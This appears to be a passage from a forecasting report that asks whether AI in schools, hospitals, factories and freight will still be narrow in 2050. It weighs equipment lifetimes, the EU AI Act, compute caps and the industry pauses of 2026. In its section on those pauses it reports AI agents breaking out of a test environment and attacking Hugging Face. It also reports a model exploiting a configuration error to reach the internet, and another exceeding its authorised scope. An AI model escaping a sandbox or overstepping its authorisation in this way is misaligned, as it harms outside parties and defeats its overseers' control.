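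The figures for the four sectors are incomplete and measure different things. Many teachers and most American doctors used AI for some of their work in 2024, while factories still buy far more conventional robots than humanoids. General AI seems to be spreading first where people already work at a computer, and much more slowly where it requires a new machine.

### How long does the old equipment last?

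For machines, a simple calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose equipment lasts L years, buyers replace an equal share of it each year, and every purchase from year T onwards is general. By 2050, the general share is

(2050 − T) ÷ L, up to a maximum of 100%.

With a life of 15 years, a switch in 2040 leaves ten years of general purchases out of fifteen, or 67%.

Real lifetimes vary by type of equipment. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that industrial robots last 12 years when it estimates how many are in use. Guidance from European radiologists is to replace scanners more than ten years old, though many hospitals keep them longer. The average lorry in the European Union is about 14 years old, according to the manufacturers' association ACEA. If purchases are steady, the average age is half the lifetime, so lorries would last about 28 years.

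| Equipment | Life | Switch in 2030 | Switch in 2040 | Switch in 2045 | Latest switch to reach half by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 10 years | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2045 |
| Industrial robot | 12 years | 100% | 83% | 42% | 2044 |
| Round figure | 15 years | 100% | 67% | 33% | Mid-2042 |
| Lorry | 28 years | 71% | 36% | 18% | 2036 |

The last column matters most, because the forecast is true for a sector if more than half of its deployments are narrow. For industrial robots, the forecast would still be right in 2050 if buyers kept choosing narrow machines until 2044. For lorries, it would be wrong only if buyers switched to general systems by 2036.

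Buyers never all switch in the same year. If the general share of purchases rises steadily from zero in 2035 to 100% in 2045, then 67% of the equipment in use in 2050 will be general, assuming a 15-year life. That is the same share as if all buyers had switched in 2040. But if the rise starts in 2030 and finishes only in 2060, the general share of equipment in use in 2050 will be about 42%, so most machines will still be narrow.

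Growth has the opposite effect, because newer machines make up a larger share of a growing fleet. If purchases rise by 7% a year, slightly less than the robotics federation expects up to 2029, a switch in 2040 would make 77% of the fleet general by 2050 instead of 67%, and a switch in 2045 would make 45% general instead of 33%.

Customers can also change a machine's scope by changing its software instead of replacing the machine. Aidoc's triage software works on images from scanners that hospitals already own, and Physical Intelligence now runs its general model over the internet for customers' existing robots. For systems like these, L is the length of the software contract, perhaps three to five years. With five-year contracts, every deployment would be general by 2050 even if customers didn't start choosing general software at renewal until 2045.

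Old hardware limits what a software update can do. A welding arm with no camera can't visually detect a misplaced door, whatever software its owner installs. An update may also broaden the model without broadening the product. A supplier could switch a camera that checks phone casings to a general model, and the workers on the line would still see the same red and green lights. The forecast would then hold for the scope of the product but not for that of the model, even though the factory had bought nothing.

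### Is 2050 far enough away?

The 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 are long enough for eight three-year software contracts or two generations of industrial robots, but not for a full generation of lorries. Slow replacement is therefore a weak reason to expect AI in tutoring or office planning to still be narrow in 2050, because buyers can reconsider every few years. It is a reasonable argument for lorries, and for factory robots if general ones do not become competitive until the 2040s. Hospitals are harder to predict, because their scanners wear out within about ten years but their procedures can last much longer.

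The date when buyers switch is much less certain than the lifetime of the equipment, and a breakthrough in AI would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in one essay, as summarised in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They also decline requests to describe 2035 or 2045, comparing this to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. "Decades" could mean two or four, and whether AI in these sectors is still narrow in 2050 depends on which.

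The replacement calculation also assumes that buyers will eventually want only general systems, but some may keep buying specialised ones because they suit fixed tasks on a production line, or because small models can handle millions of identical requests. If general systems never make up more than 40% of purchases, they can never make up more than 40% of a steady stock of equipment. AI would then still be narrow in 2050 mainly because buyers preferred narrow systems, rather than because general ones spread slowly.

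## Could law or deliberate restraint keep AI narrow?

The law already restricts some uses of AI, and in autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began asking for slower development. Either restraint could in theory keep AI narrow even if general systems were better and cheaper. So far, though, the law mostly regulates what people use AI for, and the companies' pauses have lasted weeks.

### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

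The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it performs a safety function in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. In education, Annex III covers deciding admissions, evaluating learning, choosing the level of teaching students should get and watching for cheating in exams.

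The company that sells such a system (the "provider") must declare its purpose, manage its risks, document its data and design, test its accuracy and make sure people can oversee it. The school or firm that uses it (the "deployer") must follow the provider's instructions.

The duties for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. None of these duties limits how many tasks a model may do.

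The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028 (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

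### When a school or factory gives a general model a high-risk job

Suppose a school in Lyon uses a general assistant to draft lesson plans, which is not a high-risk use. If the head then has it mark the essays that decide which pupils move up a level, the same software is being used for a purpose on the high-risk list. Wang and colleagues point out that under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. From December 2027, the school would therefore have the same legal duties as a company that supplies such software.

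Few schools could manage that, so this one would probably buy a marking product from a company that had already done the work. The company would declare a purpose such as marking French essays by pupils of a certain age. The product might run on the same model as the assistant, but it would be allowed to do much less.

In a factory, whether the high-risk duties apply depends on what the model controls. A packaging robot might use a general model to turn a worker's spoken request into a packing plan, while a separate, conventional controller stops the arm if somebody reaches in. The general model then probably has no safety function. If it also decided when to stop the arm, it would have one, and the duties could apply from August 2028. The robot's maker therefore has good reason not to let the general model control the emergency stop, but little reason to leave it out of the robot.

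The Act doesn't always favour narrow software. Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a student's learning, so a maths tutor that picks problems to suit what the pupil has mastered appears to be high-risk despite being very narrow, while a general chatbot that only explains algebra on request appears not to be. The exemption for systems that do a "narrow procedural task" doesn't cover those that profile people, as a tutor that tracks each pupil's progress may well do.

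### Why a fixed test doesn't work for a general model

Regulators can test the essay marker as its developers do, by comparing its marks with teachers' marks for the same essays. Wang and colleagues give three reasons such a test is useful. Everyone knows what the program is for, so it is clear what to test. The program accepts only one kind of input, so the test can cover its intended uses. And another tester with the same essays should get the same result.

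A general model has no single purpose to test against, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues argue that these scores are often a poor guide to performance on a particular job. The school in Lyon couldn't tell from a good score on a reasoning benchmark whether the model marks essays by weaker pupils too harshly. A firm can also change the model's behaviour after the test by fine-tuning it or rewriting the prompt.

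They make the same criticism of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. But harm also depends on who uses the model, what it is connected to and who checks the results. They recommend that regulators mainly target uses and consequences, with technical limits on models as a last resort.

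This reasoning supports the forecast about permitted scope, because if regulators can test a system properly only once someone has specified its use, they will keep asking companies to specify it. But the reasoning also weakens the case for using ordinary regulation to make the models themselves narrow.

### Does this law change what companies build?

Law can keep AI narrow indirectly. Wang and colleagues describe how EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and fell outside those rules. The law changed what companies built, but the new crops may have been no safer.

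AI companies have similar ways to avoid the high-risk duties. A company could remove marking from its tutoring product, which would make the product slightly narrower. Or it could sell a general assistant under terms that forbid marking, which would leave the software as broad as before and shift the legal risk to any school that ignored the terms. The second option is much cheaper for a company that already sells a general assistant.

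Many of the systems in this report would not be high-risk under the AI Act. A camera that looks for scratches on phone casings has no safety function, and neither does a program that plans delivery routes or an assistant that writes worksheets. The Act gives these systems no list of permitted tasks, so it supports the forecast about permitted scope only for some deployments and hardly supports the forecast about model scope. In medicine, device rules like the FDA's do more to keep AI narrow.

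### Proposals to build tools instead of AGI

Some campaigners want governments to limit AI's capabilities directly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Such a system could replace people instead of helping them, and nobody knows how to control one that surpasses us. He thinks powerful tools that people control could provide most of the benefits without that risk.

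Aguirre proposes two legal caps on computing power, one of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and one on how fast a system may run. Developers would have to report their computing use. Those who built systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim wouldn't need to prove negligence. Systems with only one or two of the properties would face lighter rules.

Aguirre's "tools" need not be narrow, however. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject but never acts on its own is general and fairly intelligent without being very autonomous. The training cap is about fifty times Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which could already write, translate and program. Even if governments adopted his plan in full, everyday AI in 2050 could still be general in model scope and perhaps in product scope.

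The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks for less. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first of its more than 100,000 signatories. They argue that people could lose their livelihoods, freedom or control of the future to machines that outperform everyone at nearly everything, so developers should have to show that such machines are safe before building them.

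A ban on superintelligence would allow anything below that level, including a system about as capable as a skilled adult in every office job. If the ban worked, it could prevent a takeover by machines, but every hospital could still have a general assistant.

### Objections to limiting capability

**Competition between states.** Governments worry that if they stopped developing AI, a rival would continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He runs Anthropic, which would lose a great deal of money in a long pause, but many people with no financial stake agree with him. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* puts Chinese models a few months behind the leading American ones. If so, an American pause of even half a year could give China the lead.

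In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the American lead is larger than that, at least in the ability to advance the technology. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The question is worth asking because fear of China is an objection only to pausing alone. Amodei's other reasons against pausing, AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would also apply to a joint pause.

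A joint pause requires each side to verify the other's compliance. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Outsiders already have trouble checking companies that agree to be checked. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators the same kind of access employees have, but thezvi reports that they haven't given full access, partly to protect trade secrets. A military laboratory would presumably share even less.

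In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making AI chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These could run existing models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training new ones. The pause might last ten years. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

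The proposal relies on a few companies dominating important parts of the chip supply chain, which would give inspectors fewer places to watch. But inspectors would also have to account for the training chips already in data centres, and a government that expected the agreement might buy extra chips beforehand.

A cap on computing power, such as Aguirre's, has another weakness. Better methods keep reducing the computing that a given result needs. At the rates mentioned earlier, two- to sixfold a year, a model that needs a thousand times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in

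log(1,000) ÷ log(6) ≈ 4 years to log(1,000) ÷ log(2) ≈ 10 years.

Even if progress in methods slowed, governments would have to keep lowering the cap on computing to hold capabilities steady until 2050. Wang and colleagues accept that regulators can easily verify computing thresholds, but warn that they miss harmful systems that need little computing and catch harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models.

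*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, a pause until 2050 would cost many lives. Aguirre replies that controllable tools can do much of this research. That is plausible for predicting a protein's shape but less certain for running an entire research programme. The economic pressure to let tools act for themselves would also remain.

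Some people want to change what companies do with AI without restricting its use. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that developers use at least 75% of their computing power to serve customers and researchers. It cites an estimate that less than 40% now goes to running models. The proposal might slow the development of new models, but it would put existing general models to work in more places, making AI less likely to stay narrow.

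### The pauses of 2026

Companies have shown some restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks. The largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

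OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

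OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. This was probably the most costly of the three decisions, since OpenAI had been about to sell the product. But its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so the decision didn't make the AI available to them any narrower.

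On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Smaller research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

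Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can check neither the original date nor the new one, and notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay was probably real, but it affected future models, not the ones customers were buying.

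| Restraint | Length | Share of the 24 years to the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause announced in August | 2 weeks | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least 6 weeks | At least 0.5% |
| The slowdown Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 4% to 8% |
| The proposed pause using inference-only chips | About 10 years | 42% |

The fourth row comes from Amodei's September essay. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The delay may improve safety, but it would push AI's arrival at a working year past 2050 only on the slowest path calculated earlier, where computer use reaches that point in early 2050. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every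 seven months, they would reach a working year in early 2031. A two-year delay would move that to early 2033, and a ten-year stop would move it to early 2041.

### Could the pauses become law?

Amodei also wants a recurring delay. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describes Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor. Anthropic has started with 14 days. Recurring waits could add up to much more than a single pause. If each generation of models takes six months to build and the wait adds a full three months, a company would build 32 generations over 24 years instead of 48. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. All 32 generations would also start from models that are already general.

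On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to set thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would limit how good models could become without restricting the range of subjects they cover. OpenAI also considers it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, as Landymore notes.

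Governments have been less willing than the companies to slow AI down. Nautilus reports that the United States and China have so far refused to do so through regulation. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. This could change fairly soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei has published his principles in time for the debate. But even if Congress passed all of his proposals, they would make general models slower to improve and safer to use without making them narrow.

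### What an agreement would have to do

An agreement that only stopped new training would come too late to keep AI narrow, because companies could keep using the general models of 2026. People have also downloaded many open-weight models, and no treaty can make them delete every copy.

An agreement would make the forecast about model scope true only if it restricted models that already exist. Holliday says inference-only chips could be set up to run only approved models. Governments could in principle use such chips to allow narrow models and block general ones, but the proposal is meant to stop training, and ordinary computers could still run small general models. The agreement would also have to include the United States, China and any other country able to make or buy enough chips, and survive six American presidential elections before the end of 2050. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty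 has lasted longer, since 1970, but several countries have built nuclear weapons outside it. Nuclear weapons also have no everyday commercial use, whereas every hospital, school and factory that gave up general AI would lose a useful tool.

Limiting product scope or permitted scope would take much less international cooperation. France could require AI in its schools to offer only a fixed list of tasks, whatever China did, because the rule would apply to the schools and not to the model's developer. Inspectors could easily check that schools complied, and the chatbots that pupils use at home wouldn't count against the forecast. Such rules could make the forecast true in schools and clinics if enough countries adopted them and kept them until 2050. China would matter most for factories because it installs most of the world's new industrial robots.
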